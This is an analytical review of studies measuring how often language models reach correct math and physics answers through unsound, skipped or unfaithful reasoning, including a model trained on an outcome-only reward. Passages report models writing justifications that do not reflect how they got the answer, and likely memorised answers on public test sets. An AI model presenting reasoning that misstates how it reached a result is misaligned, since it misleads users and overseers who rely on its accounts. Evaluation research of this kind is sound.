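Some jumps follow working that is wrong rather than missing. In October 2025, Mang and colleagues described "miracle steps", in which a correct result suddenly follows invalid or disconnected working. In one of their illustrations, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and writes the correct value, x = 73, in the next step.

With an ordinary skipped step, the lines before and after the gap are compatible, and a reader may be able to connect them. Here they contradict each other, so adding detail would not help. Llama's AIME solution is a milder case because it contains no wrong working that contradicts the answer, but the answer is just as disconnected from the text before it.

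Mang and colleagues use the term "miracle step" rather broadly. In the solution about pairs of functions, they apply it to the sudden appearance of the correct pair. But that solution would be unsound even if the model had explained how it found the pair, because the model never proved that the pair works for every n or that there are no others.

Mang and colleagues studied a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that they had trained with an outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They sampled four solutions to each of 170 problems: 30 from the 2024 AIME, 40 from the 2023 AMC (the contest that leads up to the AIME), 50 from MATH500 and 50 from OlympiadBench. Four doctoral students read the 680 solutions, decided which were false positives and classified those by type, with help from search engines and language models. They discarded five problems, one because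 it depended on a diagram and the others because they were too hard for the annotators or had solutions that the annotators were unsure how to interpret. They found 21 miracle steps in the solutions to the other 165 problems.

### Right answers without any working

A model might give a correct answer after wrong working because it could reach that answer by another route. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model give only a final answer, without working. They listed its top 64 candidates for each problem using beam search, which builds many answers token by token and keeps the most probable ones. The right answer was on the list for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. It was on the list for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of false positive.

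These rates are far above chance. On an AIME problem, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues think memorisation is a significant part of the explanation. On this account, the model was trained on the problem and its answer, memorised only the answer, and outputs it when the derivation fails. This is plausible, since all four problem sets were public well before Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025.

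They also consider three rival explanations, but their case against them is weaker than they suggest. One is that some problems are simple enough to solve without written steps. They reply that the model gets fewer than 20% of competition-level problems right on a single attempt, even when it writes out its working. But that figure is an average, and a problem can produce a false positive only if the model has reached the right answer at least once. The problems that produced the 83% and 63% figures are therefore probably easier than most.

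Guessing is another possibility, and it clearly works for some problems. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution to a puzzle about four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. One is counterfeit, and the task is to find the smallest number of weighings needed to identify it. The model first weighs the 1-gram and 2-gram coins against the other two, although the two sides would not balance even if every coin were genuine. It draws unsupported conclusions from this weighing but still gives the right answer, 2, which is one of very few plausible numbers.

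Mang and colleagues argue that their own problems are much harder to guess because the possible answers are so many and varied. They add that if guessing were the main factor, the model should do much worse on OlympiadBench, but that its rates were comparable across the sets. Those rates ranged from 33% to 73%, which is a wide range to call comparable. Even when many answers are possible, a few can be more likely than the rest. The OlympiadBench answers they print include 2, 2n − 2 and f(x) = 1/x, all of which a well-informed guesser might try early.

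The remaining alternative explanation is that the model uses cues in the problem to narrow down the answer without deriving it. Mang and colleagues print some of the candidate answers for three AIME problems and point out that they span wide ranges, which differ between problems. They take this as a sign that the model draws on relevant knowledge and is not guessing naively, but the lists are also consistent with narrowing down from cues.

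In one of these problems, two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack of n, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to count the values of n up to 2024 for which the second player can force a win. These are the 809 numbers that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. The model's candidates include 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three-quarters of 2024, and 675, which is a third, rounded. The right answer is two-fifths of 2024, rounded down, so a model could list 809 by guessing simple fractions of 2024, without solving the problem or remembering it.

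Another problem concerns a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13. The answer is 468, or 36 × 13. Of the 13 candidate answers printed for it, every one except 360 is a multiple of 13. Again, the model seems to have combined the numbers in the problem in likely ways. These examples give little reason to think that it had memorised these two answers, though it may have memorised others.

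The difference between 83% and 63% is also uncertain. Mang and colleagues do not state how many problems either figure is based on. If the 83% comes from the 21 miracle steps that the annotators found, it covers at most 21 problems. With 15 successes out of 18, for instance, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to 96%, which includes 63%. They also give no figure for problems that the model solved soundly. If that figure were also about 83%, having the answer within reach would not be specific to miracle steps.

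Even a reliable difference would not identify the cause. An answer can be among the top 64 candidates without being the one the model would choose, and Mang and colleagues describe the link with memorisation as correlational. Changing the numbers in each problem would test for memorisation more directly. A model that had memorised 245 for the AIME problem would have no stored answer for S₂₀₂₃/S₂₀₂₂, but one that could work out the ratio would get 231.

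### Working that is not on the page

A model that leaves a jump in its written solution may still have done some of the missing work. The calculations a language model carries out to choose each token can produce intermediate results that never appear in the text. Mang and colleagues' test prevented only written working, so a right answer on the list could have come from unwritten calculation, memory or a good guess. Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 model also answered a few school word problems correctly when it went straight to the answer.

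Llama could have calculated part of its AIME answer without writing the steps down. Once the ratio is known, the last three digits of p + q come from 44 × 41 + 21² = 2245, which a large model might work out without writing anything. Finding the formula for Sₙ is much harder, and no binomial coefficient appears in the solution. The model could also have memorised the answer to a published contest problem, or reached it by luck, since Wang and colleagues sampled many solutions for each problem. We can't tell from the text which of these happened.

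Human authors leave the same uncertainty. Hamami uses the philosopher Don Fallis's distinction between two kinds of gap. With an enthymematic gap, the author has the full argument in mind but leaves part of it out, often because readers can easily reconstruct it. With an untraversed gap, the author never directly checked that each step follows. The two can look identical on paper, but an annotator can avoid telling them apart by asking only whether the reader can complete the argument.

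Sometimes a model writes out its working but the annotator never sees it. Reasoning models usually produce a long draft and then a shorter solution for the user, and OpenAI does not release the full drafts of models such as o4-mini. Mang and colleagues report that their annotators found some of o4-mini's solutions so brief that they were hard to assess, and acknowledge that this may have raised its number of false positives. A step could be correct in the draft but missing from the solution. By the reader's standard this is still a jump, but it does not show that the model failed to do the work.

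A model can also write steps that had little to do with its answer. Ye and colleagues review several studies of this. Research from 2023 showed that models' explanations can leave out features of the prompt that biased their answers. Work from 2024 used causal analysis to show that models do not reliably use their intermediate steps to produce a final answer. A complete written solution is therefore weak evidence of how the model found the answer. It can still be a valid proof, because a proof only has to justify its conclusion.

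Training can influence how much a model writes down. Based on sample solutions, Ye and colleagues report that a model trained only on final answers tends to skip key steps, while one also trained on the quality of its steps gives intermediate results that a reader can check. They also used Anthropic's Claude to look for flaws in solutions with correct answers, but caution that it cannot fully replace human judgement on how much detail a solution needs or on subtle jumps that lack support.

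## How often a right answer comes with an unsound solution

Measured false-positive rates range from a few per cent on school word problems to about half on olympiad problems. Part of this range arises because models reason less reliably on harder problems. The rest comes from how researchers chose the solutions they read and what they counted as an error, so two published rates are seldom directly comparable.

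### Counts from before 2025

Counts from before 2025 are out of date because later models are far stronger. One such count covers Google's Minerva, a general model trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) read the 62-billion-parameter version's solutions to 100 MATH questions, 20 at each of the five difficulty levels. They counted a right answer as a false positive if the reasoning was incomplete or incorrect. The false positive rate was below 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5, the hardest.

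Minerva's overall rate of 8% gives more weight to the difficulty levels where it was right more often. If every level counted equally, the rate would be between 11% and 13%. A model that answered more of the hard questions correctly could therefore have a higher overall rate than Minerva, even if its rate at each level were the same.

The sample was also small. The rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each level had 20 right answers, so level 5 probably had 6 false positives in 20. A 95% confidence interval for 6 in 20 runs from about 12% to 54%.

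ProcessBench, from December 2024, is much larger. Its 3,400 solutions came from twelve Llama and Qwen models, and half of them had the right final answer. The annotators could consult a reference solution, because without one they hesitated over the harder problems. Zheng and colleagues report these results for the right answers:

| Problem set | Right answers read | With an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
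| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share of right answers with unsound solutions keeps rising even though Zheng and colleagues left the weaker models out of the two hardest sets. No model was much worse than the rest.

These shares do not describe what a user of any one model would have seen. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test software that looks for errors, so they balanced the sample to keep the weakest or strongest models from dominating it.

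### Counts from 2025

In MathOlympiadEval, from June 2025, 146 of the 204 problems ask for an answer and the rest for a proof. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B got 117 of the 146 answers right, but the graduate students who read the solutions judged only 58 of the 117 sound, so the false-positive rate was 50.4%.

The problems come from three sources. For the preliminary contest of the China Mathematical Olympiad, 28 of 52 right answers had sound solutions. The figure was 30 of 52 for problems from OpenMathReasoning, a collection that NVIDIA drew from an online forum, and 0 of 13 for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Thirteen solutions are too few to show that the models never reason soundly at this level, and the result is statistically compatible with up to about 25% of right answers having sound solutions. But IMO problems can easily produce false positives, because a contestant can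 often guess the answer from small cases and most of the difficulty lies in proving it.

Guo and colleagues write that 57.7% of the sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions contain flaws, but their table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers with sound reasoning. The table is probably correct, because this figure is consistent with its other entries. It lists 56 problems, 52 right answers and sound reasoning on 53.6% of all the problems, which is 30 problems. Dividing 30 by the 52 right answers gives 57.7%. If so, 42.3% of the right answers came with flawed reasoning.

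*Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (Boye and Moëll, 2025) reports much lower rates. Boye and Moëll gave eight models 50 high-school-level word problems, nearly all newly written, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Boye, an experienced teacher, read all 400 responses. Of the 211 right answers, 21 (10%) came with a wrong solution. The paper reports this as 5%, which is the share of all 400 responses.

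The false-positive rate differed greatly between models. The four reasoning models (o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) had 10 false positives among 153 right answers, or 7%. The other four had 11 among 58, or 19%. Mixtral, the weakest model, gave four right answers, all with wrong solutions.

The problem with the most false positives is to decide whether the edges of a cube can be numbered from 1 to 12 so that the four edges of every face have the same sum, and to find that sum. Each edge belongs to two faces, so the six sums add up to 2 × 78 = 156, and each must be 26. Every model except Mixtral got this far. Several then concluded that such a numbering exists because 156 is divisible by 6.

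A total that divides evenly by 6 does not prove that the edges of a cube can be numbered so that all six faces have the same sum. The total of the numbers 1 to 11 and 1002 also divides evenly by 6, but only two faces can contain the 1002, and the other four cannot come close to matching their sums. A sound solution has to give an actual numbering. One puts 10, 4, 7 and 5 around the top and 3, 8, 6 and 9 directly below them, with 12 on the upright edge between the 10 and the 4, then 2, 11 and 1 on the other upright edges. Only o3-mini solved the problem completely.

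*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of over 5,000 model-written proofs judged by humans, found a large difference between two strong models. Requiring a correct proof as well as a correct answer reduces final-answer accuracy by 8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and by almost 30% for OpenAI's o3. If these are shares of the right answers, as the wording suggests, they are also the models' false-positive rates.

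A much smaller model did worse. Mang and colleagues had annotators read 403 solutions that reached the right answer, all from their outcome-trained Qwen3 model, and they judged 152 (38%) unsound.

### Problems chosen for their false positives

To find out whether stronger models make the same mistakes, Mang and colleagues put together a challenge set of 32 problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini each wrote one solution to every problem, and human annotators read them all. Each model's rate covers only the problems that it answered correctly:

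| Model | Right answers | False positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 | 42.3% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48.0% |

These rates are almost certainly much higher than the same models would have on ordinary problems. Mang and colleagues kept a problem only if their small Qwen3 model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts and every right answer was a false positive. This excluded any problem the small model had solved soundly and left only those where faulty reasoning can lead to the right answer. That is partly a property of the problems themselves. For example, one of them is the question about how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy an equation. The answer is 1, so a model that finds one pair and stops looking will be right.

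A made-up case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the 32 problems came from a collection of 320, and GPT-5 solved the other 288 soundly. It would have 4 false positives among 317 right answers, a rate of 1.3% instead of 13.8%. The real rate for ordinary problems could be higher or lower than 1.3%, and the challenge set is not enough to determine it.

The set shows that leading models of 2025 still produced false positives. It also allows a rough comparison of the four models, because Mang and colleagues used none of them to choose the problems. But the samples are small, with a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 of about 4% to 32%, and o4-mini's high rate may partly reflect how little working it wrote down.

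### Models of 2026 on physics questions

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models, but only on physics. It used 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects. All 79 need several steps of reasoning, and none are multiple-choice, to make lucky guesses less likely. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to every question, in numbered steps.

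Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right final answer, and 24 of those contained an error. That is 15.6%, but most of the errors had little to do with the answer. Yeadon and colleagues sorted them by their role in the solution:

- Eight were in exploratory working or were corrected before the conclusion.
- Seven were in side remarks that the answer did not need.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic errors that made no difference to the requested result.
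- Two were substantive failures in the argument for the answer.

One of the two substantive failures concerns a mute on a violin's bridge. The question was whether the last of three quantities, a resonance frequency, goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the second quantity, an amplitude, decreases. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass, and the model's solution didn't include this argument.

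The other question asked how many eigenvalues in a physical model lie below 14. The solution claimed that all the non-zero eigenvalues come in exactly equal pairs. The two values in one such pair actually differ, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still correct.

Only the two solutions with substantive failures are clearly false positives. Errors in side remarks, or in working that the model corrected or abandoned, don't count because the answers did not depend on them. The seven solutions with numerical or algebraic errors are less clear, since they resemble the continued-fraction solution with the wrong decimal, which the annotators for Wang and colleagues did count. Between 2 and 9 of the 154 right answers (1.3% to 5.8%) are therefore false positives, depending on how many of these seven are included.

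The true rate could be higher, because annotators marked a step as an error only if it contained a false claim, not if it lacked a derivation. The Llama solution to the AIME problem, which had seven headings and no calculations, might therefore have passed as free of errors. But models in the physics study were asked to show every algebraic step, which should have made such omissions less common.

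The labels are also uncertain. Physicists read 174 of the solutions, and two language models separately debated all 237. In 79% of the cases that both methods covered, they agreed on whether the solution contained an error. The lead author settled the disagreements without knowing which label came from which method, and his decisions set the labels for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers. The reviewers knew the reference answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss when the final answer was right.

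Even the highest of these figures is far below the 50.4% for MathOlympiadEval. The newer models may reason better, but this comparison can't show that because the subject and the annotation rules also changed.

### Why harder problems have higher rates

A model can have a high false-positive rate without being especially good at guessing. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula that explains why. Let s be the chance that an attempt is sound, and let g be the chance that an unsound attempt ends in the right answer anyway. Then:

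false-positive rate = (1 − s)g ÷ (s + (1 − s)g)

Suppose g is 2%. If the model solves a problem soundly in 80% of its attempts, only 0.5% of its right answers are false positives. If it solves the problem soundly in 1% of its attempts, 66% are. The share is higher because the model produces far fewer sound solutions, even though its guesses are right equally often in both cases.

The same work tested this prediction by having human experts read solutions with right answers that models had reached after different numbers of attempts. The more attempts a model had needed, the higher the false-positive rate. Lewkowycz and colleagues found a similar effect in Minerva. For problems where only one of its 256 solutions had the right answer, they estimated a false-positive rate of 30%, against 8% for MATH as a whole.

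Difficulty is not the only factor in the formula, because g also depends on the kind of answer. An unsound attempt at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, but an AIME answer is much harder to guess. This may be why the rate does not always rise with difficulty. Across the two versions of the 4-billion-parameter model that Mang and colleagues trained, 14% of right answers on MATH (44 of 316) and 53% on OlympiadBench (124 of 236) came with unsound solutions. The rate was 45% on the AMC (107 of 236) and 41% on the harder AIME (29 of 71), though a difference that small could be chance.

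### Differences in what counts as an error

Three of these studies report rates of 8%, 14% and 18.8% for MATH. The studies differ in both the models they tested and their rules for counting errors. The table compares the rules in the studies where people read the solutions and the authors describe what they marked.

| Study | Rate | Errors that do not change the answer | Missing justification |
|---|---|---|---|
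| Lewkowycz and colleagues | 8% | Not specified | Counted |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3.5% to 51.8% | Counted | Counted if it affects validity |
| Boye and Moëll | 10% | Not specified | Counted |
| Guo and colleagues | 50.4% | Counted | Counted |
| Mang and colleagues | 38% | Counted | Counted |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 15.6% | Counted | Not counted |

Counting harmless slips as errors can raise the rate considerably. In the physics study, the rate falls from 15.6% to at most 5.8% after excluding errors in side remarks and in working that the model corrected or abandoned. MathOlympiadEval requires every step to be valid, so it counts as unsound at least one solution whose first derivation was complete and correct, the one about weekly passwords. Its rate of 50.4% is therefore somewhat too high as a measure of false positives. Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore harmless slips,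 which should give lower rates for the same solutions.

Graders also have to decide how to treat errors in exploratory working, particularly for reasoning models, which often try an idea, find a mistake and start again. Yeadon and colleagues did not penalise a model for trying an approach and dropping it, but they did count a false statement made along the way, even if the model later corrected it. In their pilot study, annotators disagreed about exploratory working more than about anything else. When Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro look for false positives, they told it to ignore errors that the solution itself corrects, such as "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2". Under that rule, up to eight of the 24 solutions that Yeadon and colleagues found flawed would have counted as free of errors.

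### Solutions that drop out of the count

The rate also depends on which solutions researchers discard. Zheng and colleagues consulted up to five annotators per solution and kept it only if three agreed on the earliest error or agreed that there was none. A solution that all five thought was wrong would therefore be discarded if two placed the earliest error at step 2, two at step 3 and one at step 5.

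A sound solution is less likely to be discarded because annotators disagree, since they don't have to agree on where an error is. The first three annotators agreed on 80% of the Omni-MATH solutions that ended up with no error marked, but on only 48% of those that ended up with an error marked. The discards therefore probably made the published rates of unsound solutions too low.

The effect could be large, since about 30% of all solutions were discarded. Zheng and colleagues do not give a separate figure for solutions with right answers. If that figure was also 30%, the 500 such solutions kept for Omni-MATH came from about 714. The published error rate is 51.8%, but the rate among all 714 would be 36% if every discarded solution was sound and 66% if every one was flawed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may also have come from especially hard problems.

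### Using a model to do the counting

Using language models instead of people to check solutions could produce rates for new models soon after their release, but the results depend on the checker. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with their annotators on the 403 right answers from the outcome-trained model. Gemini flagged 185 (46%) as unsound, while the annotators flagged 152 (38%). Gemini caught nearly all of those 152 but also rejected 41 solutions that the annotators had accepted. *Mining or Synthesis?* found the opposite bias, with model judges reporting too few unsound solutions.

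Cost is another obstacle. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes an attempt to use models to check proofs for a large test. The strongest models judged proofs well but were too expensive to use at that scale. Cheaper models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS-120B, were either too inaccurate or biased towards proofs written by particular models.

*EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems, combines an arithmetic check with a model's judgement. Its results cover recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The arithmetic check raised 3,077 flags in solutions with right answers, but the two checks together found fewer than half of the flawed steps in such solutions. A model that writes out more of its calculations can also collect more flags, because the arithmetic check has more to examine.

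## Whether logical errors and skipped steps are the most common faults

A false-positive rate does not show which errors produced it. According to Wang and colleagues, logical errors and jumps in reasoning stand out among them. This is plausible, because an answer check should reject most solutions with calculation errors but accept many with a logical error or a jump. However, few studies have counted each kind of error directly. The main count covers a single small model, and its result depends on how broadly one defines a logical error and how well the graders recognised each kind of error.

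### How an answer check changes the mix of errors

Suppose that every flawed solution contains exactly one flaw. Let n be the number of solutions with a given kind of flaw, and let s be the chance that such a solution ends in the right answer anyway. About n × s of them will then pass the answer check. Among all the flawed solutions that pass, the share with a flaw of kind k is:

share of kind k = nₖsₖ ÷ Σ nⱼsⱼ

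The sum includes every kind of flaw. A kind of error can therefore be common among solutions with correct answers either because models make it often or because it rarely makes the answer wrong.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Kind of flaw | Flawed solutions | Chance of a right answer anyway | Solutions that pass | Share before the check | Share after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
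| Calculation error | 500 | 5% | 25 | 50% | 12% |
| Logical error | 300 | 30% | 90 | 30% | 42% |
| Jump in reasoning | 200 | 50% | 100 | 20% | 47% |

Before the check, calculation errors are the most common flaw and skipped steps the least common. The check reverses that order, although the model skips no more steps than before.

There are good reasons to expect such differences. After a calculation error, later steps usually carry the wrong number through to the answer. The answer is still right only if it doesn't depend on the affected part of the number, as in the continued fraction problem. An unjustified assumption, however, may well be true. Mang and colleagues give the example of a model that assumes a triangle is equilateral to work out its area. If the problem asks for the largest possible area and the largest triangle is in fact equilateral, the answer is right but unjustified.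 A jump adds no false statement to the solution, so the answer is right whenever the model's unwritten calculation, memory or guess was right.

These chances depend on the question as well as the error. A test with many questions about absolute values, whole parts or last digits would miss more calculation errors than one that asks for exact values.

The most extreme case is a solution that stops before it reaches an answer. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (2026) examined 45 attempts by three reasoning models at 15 competition problems. Of the 11 errors, 8 occurred because the model ran out of space while following a correct approach, and 2 were logical errors that several models shared. Because there were so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the truncated share is wide, from 48% to 91%. Truncation was the most common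 failure in this sample, but it would rarely produce a false positive, because a solution without an answer cannot pass the check.

The formula doesn't account for solutions with several flaws. For example, an annotator choosing one label for the solution about pairs of functions could justify any of several.

Measuring how often each kind of flaw occurs would require a large set of solutions, with both right and wrong answers, in which experts had labelled every flaw by type. ProcessBench has the solutions, but Zheng and colleagues did not ask their experts to sort errors by type because they considered that intractable.

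### Counts from solutions with right answers

Wang and colleagues base their statement on reading the solutions and give no tally of errors. They report that some models make more logical errors and skip more steps than others on hard problems, but this doesn't show that these faults are the most common. A model could skip steps twice as often as another model and still make calculation errors more often than it skips steps.

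Mang and colleagues did publish a count. It covers the false positives that their annotators found in solutions by the outcome-trained Qwen3 model:

| Class | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational precondition | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and concluding that a rule always holds |
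| Miracle step | 21 | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Getting the sign of x wrong when only its absolute value matters |

No class of error is much more common than the others, and none is called "logical error". Whether logical errors are the most common fault depends on which of these classes one counts as logical errors.

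Errors in the largest class are the hardest to classify. Dividing by x without checking that it is not 0 is a logical error under Wang and colleagues' definitions. But if x turns out to be 2, the division was valid and the solution lacks only a sentence saying so, so one annotator might call it a skipped step. Another might call it faulty algebra and count it as a calculation error. That annotator could also count the 16/64 example as a calculation error, because the model performs an operation on a fraction incorrectly.

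These choices give three different results:

| How the annotator treats the doubtful classes | Logical errors | Jumps | Calculation or conceptual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions and coincidences are logical errors | 95 (73%) | 21 (16%) | 15 (11%) |
| Neglected preconditions are jumps | 61 (47%) | 55 (42%) | 15 (11%) |
| Neglected preconditions and coincidences are calculation errors | 39 (30%) | 21 (16%) | 71 (54%) |

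The last row goes too far, because numerical coincidence also covers solutions where the model analyses a game wrongly but happens to count the right number of winning positions, which is not an arithmetic slip. The first row follows the definitions of Wang and colleagues most closely, so it is the fairest test of their claim. There, logical errors and jumps together make up 116 of the 131 cases, or 89%. Most of these are logical errors, and jumps alone are only slightly more common than the harmless mistakes.

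Wang and colleagues allowed their annotators to ignore minor errors that leave the answer unchanged, so an annotator might have passed over many of the neglected preconditions and harmless mistakes. Without those two classes, 82 faults would remain, and logical errors would still be well ahead of jumps, at 61 (74%) to 21 (26%).

The count has other weaknesses. All the solutions come from one small model, and other models may make different errors. The model wrote four solutions to each problem and could make the same mistake in all four, so the 131 cases are not independent. In a separate comparison, the annotators judged 152 of this model's solutions unsound, which suggests some false positives are missing from the table.

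The classes may miss some skipped steps. A solution that is correct throughout but omits an essential calculation does not fit any of them well. Even the miracle step is a poor fit, because it follows disconnected or invalid working.

Mang and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro look for false positives in a larger sample. For the same model, this sample contains 232 neglected preconditions, 213 unverified assumptions, 175 miracle steps and 67 harmless mistakes. Neglected preconditions are again the most common, but there are less than a tenth more of them than unverified assumptions, compared with almost twice as many in the smaller sample. Part of this difference may be due to the larger sample excluding solutions that Gemini had given a perfect score in a separate grading.

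The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues fits the claim less well. Of its nine possible false positives, seven were numerical or algebraic errors that did not change the answer. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the annotators did not count missing derivations as errors, so they could not have recorded many skipped steps. Still, the result may mean that the strongest models now make few serious logical errors on questions they answer correctly, which would leave harmless slips as a larger share of their remaining errors.

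### Counts that include wrong answers

Other studies count errors in all solutions or only in those with wrong final answers. Their samples are larger, but they measure the mix of error types before solutions with wrong answers are removed.

For Omni-MATH, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o label the steps of model-written solutions. In the best models' solutions, logical errors were the most common type of faulty step, followed by accumulated errors (steps that are wrong because of an earlier mistake) and then calculation errors. This gives the claim only limited support, because most of the solutions had wrong answers. Of the 15 models in the study, only OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview got more than half of the final answers right.

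Because the results count steps instead of solutions, an early mistake can add many more accumulated errors to the total than a late one. The totals therefore depend on where in a solution each kind of error tends to occur. GPT-4o also had no label for a missing step, so the results cannot show how common skipped steps are.

Yoshida and colleagues avoided these problems by reading whole solutions themselves. In September 2026 they published an analysis of 583 MATH problems that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had answered wrongly:

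| Kind of error | Count |
|---|---|
| Logic and reasoning | 230 |
| Understanding of the problem | 185 |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 |
| Knowledge of mathematical concepts | 32 |
| Other | 52 |

The counts add up to 634 because some solutions contain more than one kind of error. The largest of the 21 subclasses, with 77 cases, is applying a theorem when its conditions do not hold or mishandling its conclusion. The second largest, with 69 cases, is misreading figures, tables and graphs, which a text-only model has to interpret from a written description or code. In 37 cases the model worked out the right answer and then copied it wrongly into the last line. Another 15 cases were not errors, because the reference answer was wrong or the model's answer was acceptable.

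None of the 21 subclasses covers skipped steps. This makes sense in a study of wrong answers, because leaving out a calculation does not by itself make an answer wrong. If the model also gets that calculation wrong, an annotator will probably describe the error by its result. Yoshida and colleagues also excluded solutions that reached the length limit before giving an answer, so their count has none of the truncated attempts that made up most of the errors in the 15-problem study.

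Golladay and Bani Yaghoub (2025), in *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems*, did include classes for omissions. They gave three models 30 problems from a Missouri college competition, which the models were less likely to have seen in training than problems from the standard tests. A solution could contain several errors. The table shows four of their eleven classes, as a share of each model's errors in solutions with wrong answers:

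| Kind of error | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical error | 39% | 18% | 30% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 12% | 24% | 10% |
| Rushed to conclusion | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Computational error | 5% | 11% | 30% |

Logical errors are clearly the most common fault only for GPT-4o-mini. For DeepSeek-V3 they tie with computational errors, and for Gemini the two kinds of omission together make up 42%. But these percentages are based on very few errors. Judging by the separate figures for calculus, geometry and discrete mathematics, GPT-4o-mini made 41 errors, Gemini 17 and DeepSeek-V3 10, so DeepSeek-V3's 30% represents only three errors.

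The boundary between logical errors and omissions is also unclear. Golladay and Bani Yaghoub explain that in many instances of incomplete reasoning, the model checked one or two cases and assumed the rest. Mang and colleagues would call this inductive overgeneralisation, and it is a logical error under Wang and colleagues' definitions. Counting these instances as logical errors would widen that category's lead and leave fewer omissions.

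Counts from wrong answers can still help to rank errors among right ones. Suppose that w solutions with a certain flaw have wrong answers, and that s is again the chance of a right answer despite the flaw. The number of solutions with this flaw and a right answer is then about:

w × s ÷ (1 − s)

In the invented example, 475 of the 500 solutions with calculation errors have wrong answers, and 475 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 gives the 25 with right answers. The multiplier s ÷ (1 − s) rises with s, the share of solutions with a given type of error that still reach the right answer. So if logical errors outnumber calculation errors among wrong answers, and are also less likely to make the answer wrong, they must outnumber them by an even larger ratio among right answers.

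Yoshida and colleagues found 230 logical errors and 135 errors in arithmetic and algebra. With the invented chances of 30% and 5%, these would correspond to about 99 logical errors and 7 calculation errors in the same model's right answers. The exact figures mean little, but logical errors would still be more common with any chances that are higher for them than for calculation errors. This is probably the best argument that logical errors are more common than calculation errors among false positives, and it does not rely on the small Qwen3 model. It gives no estimate for skipped steps because there is no count of them to start from.

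Misreadings of the problem were also common among the wrong answers, with 185 cases, and the same formula applies to them. A model that misreads a problem usually answers a different question, so few of its answers should be right, though there are exceptions, such as the superfactorial problem. Wang and colleagues would also count some of the 185 as logical errors, including 31 in which the model added a condition to the problem.

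### How far the labels can be trusted

All of these counts depend on recognising and classifying errors correctly. GPT-4o labelled the errors for Omni-MATH. ProcessBench tests how well it finds errors, because experts had marked the first faulty step, if any, in each solution. Zheng and colleagues gave models a problem and a solution and asked them to give the number of the first faulty step or say that there was none.

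They scored each model with an F1, which combines its accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones. On a flawed solution, the model had to name exactly the step that the experts had marked. The F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

The F1 is low for a model that does well on only one of the two groups, and it would be zero for a model that accepted every solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted 88.0% of the sound solutions to Omni-MATH problems but found the first error in only 6.9% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of these two rates is about 47%, but the F1 is 12.7.

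GPT-4o found the first error in 45.2% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and accepted 65.6% of the sound ones, for an F1 of 53.5. In the other flawed solutions, it missed the first error or placed it at the wrong step. If a model picks the wrong step, its label for the type of error can be right only by luck. OpenAI's o1-mini did much better on the same solutions, with an F1 of 82.4.

The F1 of 53.5 may understate how reliable the Omni-MATH labels are. GPT-4o had a reference solution to compare against when it labelled steps for Gao and colleagues, but not in the ProcessBench test. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked models to find the first error in flawed solutions from two collections, with and without a reference solution. The reference raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 39.3% to 43.7% on solutions to MATH problems, and from 54.5% to 63.6% on school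 word problems. Choosing a step at random would have been right 9.5% and 18.3% of the time, respectively.

The gain is small partly because a correct solution may use a different method from the flawed one or divide the work into different steps. When Srivatsa and colleagues first had the model use the reference to correct the flawed solution while keeping its method, GPT-4o's accuracy on the MATH problems rose, but only to 49.4%.

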